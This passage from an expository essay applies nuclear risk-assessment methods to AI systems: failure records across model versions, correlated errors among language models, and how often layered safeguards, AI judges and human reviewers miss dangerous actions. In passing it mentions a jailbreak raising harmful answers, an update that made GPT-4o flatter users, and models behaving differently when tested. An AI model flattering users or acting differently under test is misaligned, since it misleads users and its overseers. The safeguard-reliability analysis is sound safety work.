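One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the distance the new version must drive. With 20 points, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. It needs more because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that the old version met its goal and has only a weaker belief about the new one. Under these assumptions, a longer clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because the worst case allows for an old version that was nearly perfect and a new one that is not, and every clean mile by the old version makes that combination more plausible.

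Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove this oddity by making the stronger assumption that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. They consider this reasonable when the developer adds an independent safety monitor and changes nothing else, because the new version can then fail only where the old one would have failed too. Even then, if the assessor is 90% sure that the change did no harm, an endless clean record for the old version guarantees only 90% confidence in the new one. By their formula, raising that to 95% takes about 69 million clean miles from the new version itself, as many as the first version needed.

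Developers can also make smaller claims. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much further the cars can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed level. Each stretch of driving without an accident extends the horizon, so a company can start with a few cars and add more as the evidence grows. Since the horizon is a distance, a larger fleet reaches it sooner. The calculation also relies on a constant accident probability, which an update may change.

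### From one AI model to the next

Copies of an AI model share the same weights. Unlike most programs, the model may answer the same request differently each time, so repeating a test can be informative. But the copies are still a single design, and testing them doesn't directly measure how often the next version will fail. A retrained model has different weights and may also have different training data, methods and tools. In a hierarchical model of AI failures, each version would correspond to a pump, and a developer has only a few versions.

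Each version may also have little time to build up a record, because new models now often come out weeks apart. A developer can easily run 3,000 or even three million tests between releases, but it has less chance to observe harms that appear only after months of real use.

Pooling versions can still be reasonable because successive models from one developer often share much of their training data and reflect many of the same design habits, so they probably share weaknesses too. Suppose a developer has measured how often many earlier versions gave dangerous help on a standard set of requests. The rates fit a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the next version belongs to the same population, the developer can estimate, before testing it, a 95% chance that its rate is below 1 in 1,000.

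For setting this limit, billions of requests to older versions provide as much evidence as about 3,000 clean tests of the new one. If versions differed by a factor of only 1.5 either side of the median, the older requests would provide as much evidence as about 20,000 tests. How much pooling helps therefore depends on how much safety-relevant behaviour varies from version to version.

Some of the evidence on whether one version of a model's failures can predict another's is discouraging. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. With a well-known jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, GPT-4's share fell by more than half, from 78% to 31%,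 but GPT-3.5's hardly changed, from 100% to 96%. In April 2025 OpenAI updated a later model, GPT-4o, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model too ready to flatter users and agree with them.

These cases are old and far too few to give a population curve, but they show that a rate can change fourfold in either direction in three months under the same product name. A developer with dozens of versions and a fixed set of tests could measure the variation properly, at least for common failures. For a catastrophe that no version has yet caused, the count for every version would be zero, and the developer would learn almost nothing about how much the versions differ.

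A developer might also extrapolate from the trend across models. If dangerous answers have become rarer with each release, the developer might expect the next model to continue the improvement. This is reliability growth again, but it is harder to apply here because developers make new models to be more capable and not only to remove faults. Zhao and colleagues consider a similar trend in driverless cars, the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over. They find it useful for planning but reject it as a direct basis for safety decisions.

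Single requests are a better population because they outlast any one model. A developer can take a random sample of last month's requests, run them through the new model and count the failures before release. Butler and Finelli give this approach some support. They found that even very strict requirements become testable if a system receives inputs rarely in service and testers can run through them quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets their 10⁻⁹ target.

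An AI safeguard that matters only in rare emergencies might be in that position, if testers could produce realistic emergencies and judge each response reliably. But people will ask a more capable model for different things, so last month's requests may not represent next month's. Requests within one conversation are also not independent. Salako and Zhao (2023) extended conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests and found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed. For an agent that takes many steps, old requests supply only the starting point, because the agent's own actions determine what it encounters next. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

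An old failure record transfers best when the developer keeps the model and adds a safeguard. A filter that can only block answers cannot add harmful ones, so the earlier failure rate remains a reasonable upper limit if people keep using the system in the same way. If the developer instead keeps the filter and replaces the model, the earlier rate may no longer be an upper limit, because the new model may produce harmful answers of a kind the filter has never had to catch. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about driverless cars, where changing the machine-learning core changes which failures the safety subsystem has to handle.

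## Failures with a shared cause

Even a failure record that transfers well gives only the failure rate of one unit, and most accident sequences require several units to fail. In the diesel example, we multiplied 0.03 by 0.03 to get the probability that both diesels fail, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Two diesels in one building may share a fuel supplier, a maintenance crew and a manufacturer, and a mistake by any of these can stop both. Analysts call this a common-cause failure.

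Suppose that a tenth of each diesel's failures have a cause that also stops the other one, and call this share β. If each diesel fails with probability q, both fail with probability

βq + [(1 − β)q]²

where the first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With q = 0.03 and β = 0.1, this is 0.003 + 0.0007, or about 0.0037, instead of 0.0009. The frequency of core damage rises in proportion, from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or from once in 110,000 years to once in 27,000.

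A utility might respond by buying a third identical diesel. If failures were independent, this would make losing every diesel about 33 times less likely. With β at 0.1, the probability falls only from 0.0037 to 0.0030, because the shared cause stops all three. More reliable diesels also help less than they would if failures were independent. With the modern q of 0.0022, a double failure becomes about 17 times less likely if β stays at 0.1, compared with about 190 times under independence.

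### Beta and alpha factors

The formula above is the beta-factor model, the simplest of several. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), it applies to events in which two or more components are out of action at about the same time as a direct result of a shared cause. If a pump stops because its power supply has failed, the analyst should include that dependence in the fault tree, so β covers only the shared causes that the trees leave out. Each such cause reaches several components through a coupling mechanism, such as a shared location or a maintenance crew that uses the same faulty procedure on all of them.

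Analysts estimate β by counting failures. Suppose the records for pairs of diesels contain 98 events in which one failed and 2 in which both did. That makes 102 failed diesels, 4 of them in double failures, so β is 4/102, or about 0.04.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause stops every component in the group, which is a poor description of four pumps when a bad batch of seals disables two. The alpha-factor model instead sorts events by how many components failed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define it for a group of m components as

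αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k components failed. In the diesel records above, α₂ is 2/100. For a pair, the two models are connected by β = 2α₂ ÷ (1 + α₂).

*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) puts the general American starting value for α₂ at 0.0205, which also gives a β of about 0.04. Ma and colleagues found starting values 40 to 70% lower for generators, so the 0.1 in the example is high for a modern American plant. Even a β of 0.02 would make the loss of two modern diesels ten times as likely as the figure obtained by multiplying their separate failure probabilities.

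These estimates are based on few events. American plants recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, and complete failures of a whole group fell from 25 to 2. The plants have probably become safer, but Ma and colleagues expect the shortage of events to make future estimates harder.

Dividing the events by cause leaves even fewer for each estimate. Wishart and colleagues, who work for EPRI and the reactor maker Westinghouse, report that about a quarter of the cause-specific entries have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. They consider any entry above 20 undetermined. The database also allows only one cause per event, although a pump may fail both because steam leaked into a room and because a crew had left the pump's control cabinet there unsealed.

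Failures under extreme environmental stress do stand out, with an α₂ of 0.219, about ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues would take these events out of the averages and model them as consequences of the storm or flood that started the accident. This seems right, since an average β would have been little use at Fukushima, where the wave that began the accident also disabled nearly all of the diesels.

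### Browns Ferry and the square-root method

The candle fire at Browns Ferry on 22 March 1975 reached equipment that was meant to be separate. Design rules required the cables of redundant safety systems to run apart, so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both. Lewis and colleagues reported violations of these rules at the plant. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The operators could then no longer keep the pressure low, and their only remaining source of water was a pump built for another purpose and too small for the long term, but workers repaired the valves in time.

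WASH-1400 put the chance that such a fire would melt the core at about 1 in 300. Rasmussen's team used an exponential curve for the valves, which gave a 63% chance that the last four would have failed sooner. But all four ran on compressed air from one tank, which had run out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

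Rasmussen's team had a general method for failures with shared causes. It calculated a lower bound on the joint probability by assuming that the parts failed independently, chose an upper bound by assuming strong dependence, and took the square root of their product:

P = √(P_lower × P_upper)

This gives the median of a log-normal distribution if the two bounds are equally far from it on a logarithmic scale. The panel used three neighbouring control rods in a boiling water reactor to show how the method can go wrong. Each rod fails to insert with probability 10⁻⁴, so the lower bound is 10⁻¹². For the upper bound, the team assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives 10⁻⁶. The square-root method then gives 10⁻⁹. If the team had assumed a normal distribution, it would have taken the ordinary average, which is about 500 times higher.

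Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They thought the lower bound was absurdly low, and saw no reason to believe that the upper bound was too high by the same factor. The method would have caused little error for the diesels, where the bounds are 0.0009 and 0.03 and the square root of their product is 0.005, close to the beta-factor result. But when the bounds are a million times apart, the answer depends mostly on which average the analyst prefers.

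The panel preferred an estimate from operating experience. The disabled scram system at the West German reactor was the only case in 659 reactor-years. Allowing for monthly tests, that gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, four to five times WASH-1400's figure. The panel also thought the main protection against shared-cause failures had to be dealing with the fires, floods, earthquakes and human errors that start them, since most of these are known.

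### Programs written separately

Copies of a program share every fault, so some engineers have asked several teams to write the same program separately and then combined the outputs by vote. Advocates of this method, called N-version programming, assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs by students at two American universities. The students worked alone from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

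Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

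Knight and Leveson limited the result to this one application. They concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Programmers do not need to share any training for this to happen, because some inputs are simply harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the consequence. If θ is the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input, two programs written independently both fail with probability

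E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and that each program fails on half of these and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 200 inputs, and two programs fail together once in 400, where multiplication predicts once in 40,000.

### How alike the errors of AI models are

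Copies of one AI model share all its weaknesses. Models from different companies have different weights, but their developers train them by similar methods on much of the same public text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for company and design, which suggests that errors become more alike as models improve. However, these figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often two models fail together.

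*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. Any forecasters will also err in the same direction when an event surprises them all.

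Computer programs allow a more direct test. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 models attempted the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which the specification required.

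The ratio of 3.7 is lower than the students' ratio of ten, but it depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. One very poor program raised the number of joint failures expected by chance, and so lowered the ratio. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, the students' language, the ratio was 155.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in the million tests, while the average group of three failed 131 times, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the technique. But if the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

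Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs from a mix of models by vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. That figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model, so mixing models is worthwhile.

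### Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards

Developers often describe their safeguards as layers that each catch some of what the others miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that two techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 will both fail with probability 0.01 if their failures are independent. It then examines whether real techniques share too many weaknesses for this assumption to hold.

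In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the calculation on safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked. Each was checked by a layer of 174 fixed rules, which search the text for dangerous patterns, and by four AI judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
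|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. This corresponds to a β of nearly 0.5 in the beta-factor model, far above the values for diesels. The rules and the judge, by contrast, failed together about as often as multiplying their separate miss rates predicts. That result comes from only seven joint misses, so the true rate of joint misses could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. On a set of actions from an area the rules covered poorly, the rules missed more than half of the dangerous ones, and their failures were no longer close to independent of the judges'. Nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat both safeguards at once.

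The effect of β is larger when the safeguards are better. Suppose that each safeguard misses one harmful request in a hundred:

| β | Two safeguards both miss | Three safeguards all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

With β at 0.5, the third safeguard adds almost nothing. Without data on joint failures, an analyst can safely claim only that the whole set misses no more than its best member does.

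Getting evidence that safeguards fail independently takes away much of the advantage of working from components. If two safeguards were independent, about 3,000 tests of each without a failure would support a joint failure rate of one in a million. Without that assumption, a developer would need to test about three million harmful requests and find none that both safeguards missed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that no experiment can establish the independence of separately written programs at very low failure rates.

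A developer can support more modest claims. If the first safeguard misses 1% of harmful requests, a test with 30,000 harmful requests will produce about 300 misses. If the second safeguard catches all 300, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of what the first one misses. This supports the claim that both safeguards miss at most 1 in 10,000 requests of that kind.

Ordinary operating records will not contain these counts, because a request that the first filter blocks never reaches the second. The developer would have to run every safeguard on every sampled request, even those another safeguard had already stopped, and record the version of each safeguard used. Yang requested one model as a judge and found that the provider had substituted another version in 50 of 112 batches. The developer also has to decide what counts as a miss. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed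 depending on whether passing an action to a human reviewer counted as catching it.

Someone also has to judge which requests were harmful, and an AI model is a poor choice if it shares the safeguards' weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of the same problem when similar models write, defend and test software. A joint failure that the tester also misses would not be counted.

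The usual reply is that developers can design for diversity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a system for keeping AI agents within the law, spreads its safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations because correlated failures reduce the benefit of layers. Yang's results support this, at least for mechanisms. In total across the four possible sets of three AI judges, adding the fixed rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the judges had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught 22. These counts treat escalations as misses. A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. An extra package of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the judges would have stopped every additional action it caught.

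Barriers that do not involve AI should reduce the dependence further. If an agent has no permission to delete a database, its request to do so is blocked even if the judge fails to recognise it as dangerous. The permission system may still depend on the same servers or administrator account as the judge, but engineers can find such connections and include them in a fault tree, as Ma and colleagues recommend for digital controls that operate several reactor systems. A human reviewer is also a different kind of safeguard from an AI judge, though less so if the reviewer sees only a summary written by the same model.

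## Error rates for human operators

Fault trees treat a reactor operator or a human reviewer as a component that can fail, so analysts need failure probabilities for people too. People don't fit this treatment well because, unlike a pump, an operator reads the situation, judges what is wrong and tries something else if the first attempt doesn't work. Nuclear analysts have nevertheless estimated failure probabilities for operators since WASH-1400, and their attempts are the closest precedent for doing the same for an AI model.

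### Breaking a task into steps

The first formal method of human reliability analysis came out of nuclear weapons assembly. Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented an early version of his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1962, according to Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*. Swain then adapted it to reactors for WASH-1400. The final version came out in 1983 as Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. It works like this:

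1. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing a switch.
2. Each step gets a nominal error probability, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for a skilled action.
3. The analyst raises or lowers this for performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make errors more or less likely. They include stress, training, the layout of displays and the quality of written procedures.
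4. The analyst corrects for dependence, because a person who has made one mistake may be more likely to make the next, and a colleague may share it.

Operators at Surry would have to open two valves 20 to 30 minutes after a large pipe break so that the emergency pumps could reuse the spilled water. For this step, an appendix to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's WASH-1400 starts from an error rate of 0.1 per person because the operators would be under stress.

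The analysts put the probability that the operators would open the wrong valves at 0.01. They made no allowance for a colleague checking, since operators tend not to regard picking the wrong switch as a believable mistake. They expected three-quarters of the wrong choices to involve the switches beside the right ones, which had similar numbers and labels. A later step uses those same switches, which gives the operator a 0.9 chance of noticing the mistake. The result is 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.00075, which they rounded to 0.001. The printed calculation leaves out the other quarter of the wrong choices. If nobody caught any of those, they would add 0.0025, more than three times the unrounded 0.00075.

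The operators might also do nothing. An alarm tells them to act within two minutes, and the analysts assumed that three people would be in the room. If each misses the cue with probability 0.1, independently of the others, all three miss it with probability 0.001. But three people who have lived through the same half hour may well share the same wrong idea. The 1983 handbook has five levels of dependence for such cases. In the formulas, N is the error probability a person would have alone, and the last column applies the same level to the second and third person:

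| Dependence | Chance of failing after a colleague has failed | With N = 0.1 | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The estimate changes by a factor of 100 depending on which level the analyst picks. Swain and his co-author never documented a basis for the weights in these formulas. They advised revising the weights once data became available, but analysts still use them unchanged.

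### Where WASH-1400's human error rates came from

Nobody had counted operators' errors and their opportunities to make them. The Atomic Energy Commission collected reports of mistakes, but generally not in a form that Rasmussen's team could use, so the team borrowed figures from the British and Danish nuclear agencies and a British chemical company. Most of these figures were estimates by technical staff. Sandia supplied error rates from weapons work. A few figures came from closely matching experience. In British plants, for example, workers left large hand-operated valves in the wrong position after about one in a hundred non-routine operations.

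Error rates in emergencies were harder to estimate because no crew had ever faced a large pipe break, so the team turned to two military studies. In one, bomber crews who had survived emergencies in flight reported that 16% of their critical actions had made things worse or failed to help. In the other, researchers made army recruits believe that mortar shells were landing closer and closer to their post, and up to a third of new recruits ran away instead of doing the task that would have stopped the shelling. The team based its average error rate of 0.2 to 0.3 under high stress on these studies. It also drew a curve of the error rate after a large pipe break, which fell from 0.9 at five minutes to 0.1 at thirty minutes and 0.01 after several hours.

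Two specialists then adjusted the rates for particular tasks. They had watched and interviewed operators, who explained normal operation fluently but sometimes hesitated over where the emergency switches were. The specialists made their estimates separately and always agreed to the nearest factor of ten. Their agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because both had studied the same plants and the same borrowed data. The team relied on judgement at almost every stage and was fairly open about it. It refused to use any human error rate below 1 in 100,000, however many checks the procedure contained.

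The method also makes little allowance for what people do well. WASH-1400 did not give credit for human adaptability. Lewis and colleagues considered this omission a major source of overestimated risk, and cited how operators improvised at Browns Ferry.

### Slips and wrong diagnoses

The operators at Three Mile Island had to deal with two quite different kinds of mistake. The first was a slip. Someone had left two valves on the emergency feedwater system shut, probably after a test two days earlier. WASH-1400 had put the rate of a very similar slip at 0.01 for forgetting to reset one valve after a test and 0.001 for forgetting both. The operators found and opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay probably made little difference to the core.

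Latent errors, which go unnoticed until something else goes wrong, are common. INEEL's *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2001) counted 270 human errors in 37 events at American plants, and latent errors outnumbered errors made during the response by four to one. The analysts chose events in which people played a large part, so the count does not show how often people cause such events. But the events averaged seven errors each, which suggests that errors come in clusters.

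The operators' more damaging mistake was misdiagnosing the accident. The control-panel light for the stuck relief valve showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank where the operators read the water level, so the system looked too full while it was losing water. They had been trained not to let that tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They therefore cut back the emergency pumps, which would have been reasonable if the system had been too full.

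The operators at Three Mile Island picked the switch they wanted, so a rate for picking the wrong switch does not cover their error. One false belief produced most of their later mistakes, so the probabilities of those mistakes cannot be multiplied as if they were independent. THERP handles diagnosis mainly with a curve on which the chance of failure falls as the crew gets more time. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours, but the instrument readings kept seeming to confirm their false belief. The leak stopped only after someone who had just arrived suggested closing a backup valve.

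### Testing the methods on crews

For decades, analysts had little evidence on whether their predictions were accurate. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first large test. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant worked through accidents in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, including THERP, to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. The crews did not know in advance which accidents they would face, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

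Even without the highest and lowest figures for each action, the predictions typically spanned a factor of about a hundred for accidents with a broken steam generator tube and about ten for accidents with a loss of feedwater. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic.

Many teams also underestimated how difficult the hardest actions would be. One such action was dealing with a relief valve that stayed partly open while its indicator showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island. Every crew that faced this failed to deal with it in the time allowed, but one team had put the chance of failure at 0.025. That team had assumed that crews would have no trouble diagnosing the problem once they were following the right procedure.

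In another scenario, two of three water-level gauges were faulty, so the reading that should have prompted the crews to start last-resort cooling never appeared. Seven of ten crews started it too late to meet the target. Of the three that met it, two did so only because they had mistakenly let the pressure rise, which triggered a different instruction. All seven late crews still started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had applied THERP's rules for dependence, so they expected a crew that failed once to be much more likely to fail again. They had not allowed enough for the new information that reaches a crew as an accident develops.

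The methods did better at ranking actions by difficulty. Taken together, they put the harder actions above the easier ones, although individual teams often got the order wrong. Analysts who wrote out how a crew might go wrong often described what later happened in the simulator, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. The test provided very little information about easy actions, because zero failures among 14 crews is consistent with any error rate from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8, and nearly all the predictions fell in that range.

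Since almost every team in Norway had used a different method, nobody could tell whether the spread came from the methods or the analysts. In an American follow-up, two teams applied each of four methods, and a ninth team applied a hybrid. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports results for four crews performing four actions in an American plant's training simulator. All four crews failed the hardest action, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. Most methods ranked the actions correctly, but many teams again underestimated the chance of failing the hardest.

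Teams using the same method mostly agreed to within a factor of ten. They differed in how they divided up the task, how much time they thought it would take, how they rated the conditions and whether they allowed for errors being caught. SPAR-H gave the least consistent results. It is a simplified method derived from THERP in which, according to NRC guidance, the analyst classifies a task as diagnosis, action or both before rating the conditions. Teams also agreed poorly on the easiest action, apparently because analysts have no common view of how often a good crew fails in good conditions. The American teams had visited the plant, and some had already taken part in the first study, so practice may explain part of their better results.

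### Treating an AI model like an operator

To model operator error, analysts needed only a list of tasks, an error rate for each, and some idea of which conditions change that rate. They didn't need a theory of how the brain works. A developer could do the same for an AI model whose tasks are reading alerts, deciding whether a request is dangerous, and calling tools. The conditions that change its error rates might include a long conversation, vague instructions, or an unfamiliar tool.

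The developer would also have much better data. Halden had 14 crews, but a developer can run a model through the same scenario 14,000 times, and if the model never failed, its failure rate would probably be below about 1 in 5,000. Ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination 3,000 times takes about three million runs, which is practical for short tasks. The developer could measure nearly all the rates directly, whereas Swain had to borrow rates from weapons assembly.

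One objection to applying this method to AI models is that they change faster than human abilities do. Analysts can still use THERP's rates after several decades because today's operators read gauges much as their predecessors did, but a developer may replace a model within weeks. The effect of a condition can change along with the basic rate. In the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions by Chen and colleagues, a jailbreak multiplied the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered by about four in March and six in June. For GPT-3.5, it multiplied the share by 50 in March and 12 in June. A multiplier measured on one model in March would therefore have been wrong for the other model, and for the same model in June.

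The Halden crews worked at one plant and followed the same procedures, yet they varied more than most of the methods assume. This weakens another contrast people draw with AI, that trained crews are similar enough for an error rate from some crews to apply to the rest. Copies of one AI model are much more alike, which makes the model's error rate easier to measure. But they are also more likely than three human operators to all make the same mistake. If three copies see the same misleading display, their errors are likely to be close to the bottom row of the dependence table.

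The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows which conditions most affect a model's error rate. Even for people, the methods that Boring surveys use from one to fifty performance shaping factors, though psychologists have studied stress and fatigue for generations. A model may fail because of a change in wording that no human would notice, and three million tests would not reveal this if they covered the wrong ten conditions. Human reliability analysis also generally assumes that operators are trying to keep the plant safe, which would not be true of a model working against its developer.

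The precedent of human operators therefore supports measuring an AI model's error rates on narrow tasks, separately for each version of the model. It gives much less support for predicting serious misjudgements in untested situations, since analysts predicted these poorly even for people.

### How often supervisors miss an AI system's errors

Many AI developers rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. WASH-1400's specialists would have expected little from this. They gave an inspector walking round the plant after maintenance a 0.5 chance of missing a fault, because the task was dull and passive. They also gave very little credit for a signature confirming that someone had done a job. One technician they watched had calibrated the same instruments so often that he knew what each reading should be, and they thought he might "see" a normal value when the actual reading was abnormal.

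Experiments with AI advice suggest that the 0.5 was not too pessimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The researchers made about a quarter of the suggestions wrong, and radiologists who see errors less often may be even less alert to them.

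Training people to use AI does not seem to stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with a language model's help. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those given sound advice.

If a reviewer misses half of a model's errors, review only halves the rate at which errors get through. An analyst who assumed that the same reviewer misses 1 in 100 would make the whole system look fifty times safer than it is. Developers can measure the actual miss rate by planting known errors among the outputs their reviewers check, as long as the planted errors are rare enough that the reviewers don't start looking for them.

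## Which parts of an AI system could have a measured failure rate

Planting errors works because the developer knows how many were planted and can count how many the reviewers missed. For every other part of an AI system, an analyst likewise needs to count demands on the part and its failures, and also needs a clear boundary around the part and enough similar units to learn from. Nuclear plants often lacked a count of demands. AI developers can log every request to their servers, but they mostly struggle to count failures, because many look like ordinary answers.

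### Chips and servers

The chips that train and run AI models are the closest thing in the system to pumps and diesels. Manufacturers make them in large numbers, they do similar work for years, and they usually stop when they fail. Meta published counts from the training of one of its models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, a job running on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. The rate is

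419 ÷ (16,384 × 54 × 24) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ interruptions per GPU-hour

which is one per GPU about every six years. With so many events, chance variation in the count adds an uncertainty of only about 8% either way.

Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. With eight GPUs to a server, that comes to 3.0 hardware failures per thousand server-days. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) gave rates of 6.5 and 2.3 for two other Meta clusters with older chips. The three rates differ by less than a factor of three, so an analyst could pool them much as the nuclear industry pools failure data from its diesel generators.

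Some chips keep running but return wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Meta counted six cases in the 54 days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and Google expected one every week or two when it trained its first Gemini models. Meta's count includes only the corruption that somebody detected. If it were complete, the 90% interval of about 2.6 to 11.8 events would be tolerable. A developer could estimate the undetected cases by running a sample of calculations on two chips and comparing the results.

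Hardware parts have the best failure data, but in a fault tree for misuse they probably contribute little to the chance that a safeguard fails. If one GPU ran 10,000 filter checks an hour, corruption would begin about once in 35 billion checks at Meta's rate. A defective chip might spoil many checks before anyone noticed, but a filter that misses even one harmful request in a thousand would still fail far more often for other reasons.

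### Serving software and access controls

Serving software passes users' requests to the model and returns the answers. Its failures are easy to define, and developers can express them as a share of requests. OpenAI reported that on 4 December 2024 a misconfigured load balancer made every request to OpenAI's API fail for four minutes. Later that day, an upgrade to another part of the network caused 45% of requests to fail during a 90-minute disruption.

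If traffic was steady, about 45 minutes' worth of requests failed that day. That could be millions of failures, but only two mistakes caused them. An analyst who treated each failed request as a separate event would get an interval for the failure rate that was far too narrow. A more useful rate is the number of configuration changes and upgrades that went wrong, divided by the total number made.

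In another outage, a circuit breaker, which pauses automatic changes when something looks wrong, had stopped some scheduling operations. Other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information, and they all ran at once when the breaker was released. OpenAI reported that several inference engines, the programs that run the models, then went out of service together for about 30 minutes. A fault tree that listed the engines as independent would have left out this shared cause.

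An outage matters for safety mainly if it disables a check while the model keeps running. Engineers can prevent this by making the system refuse every request when the check does not respond. They can test this safeguard by switching the check off.

Access controls determine which people and programs may read a file, run a command or copy a model's weights. The boundary is usually clear, and each decision is right or wrong under a written rule. However, as with other software, a billion correct decisions are little evidence that the controls will handle a new combination of permissions correctly.

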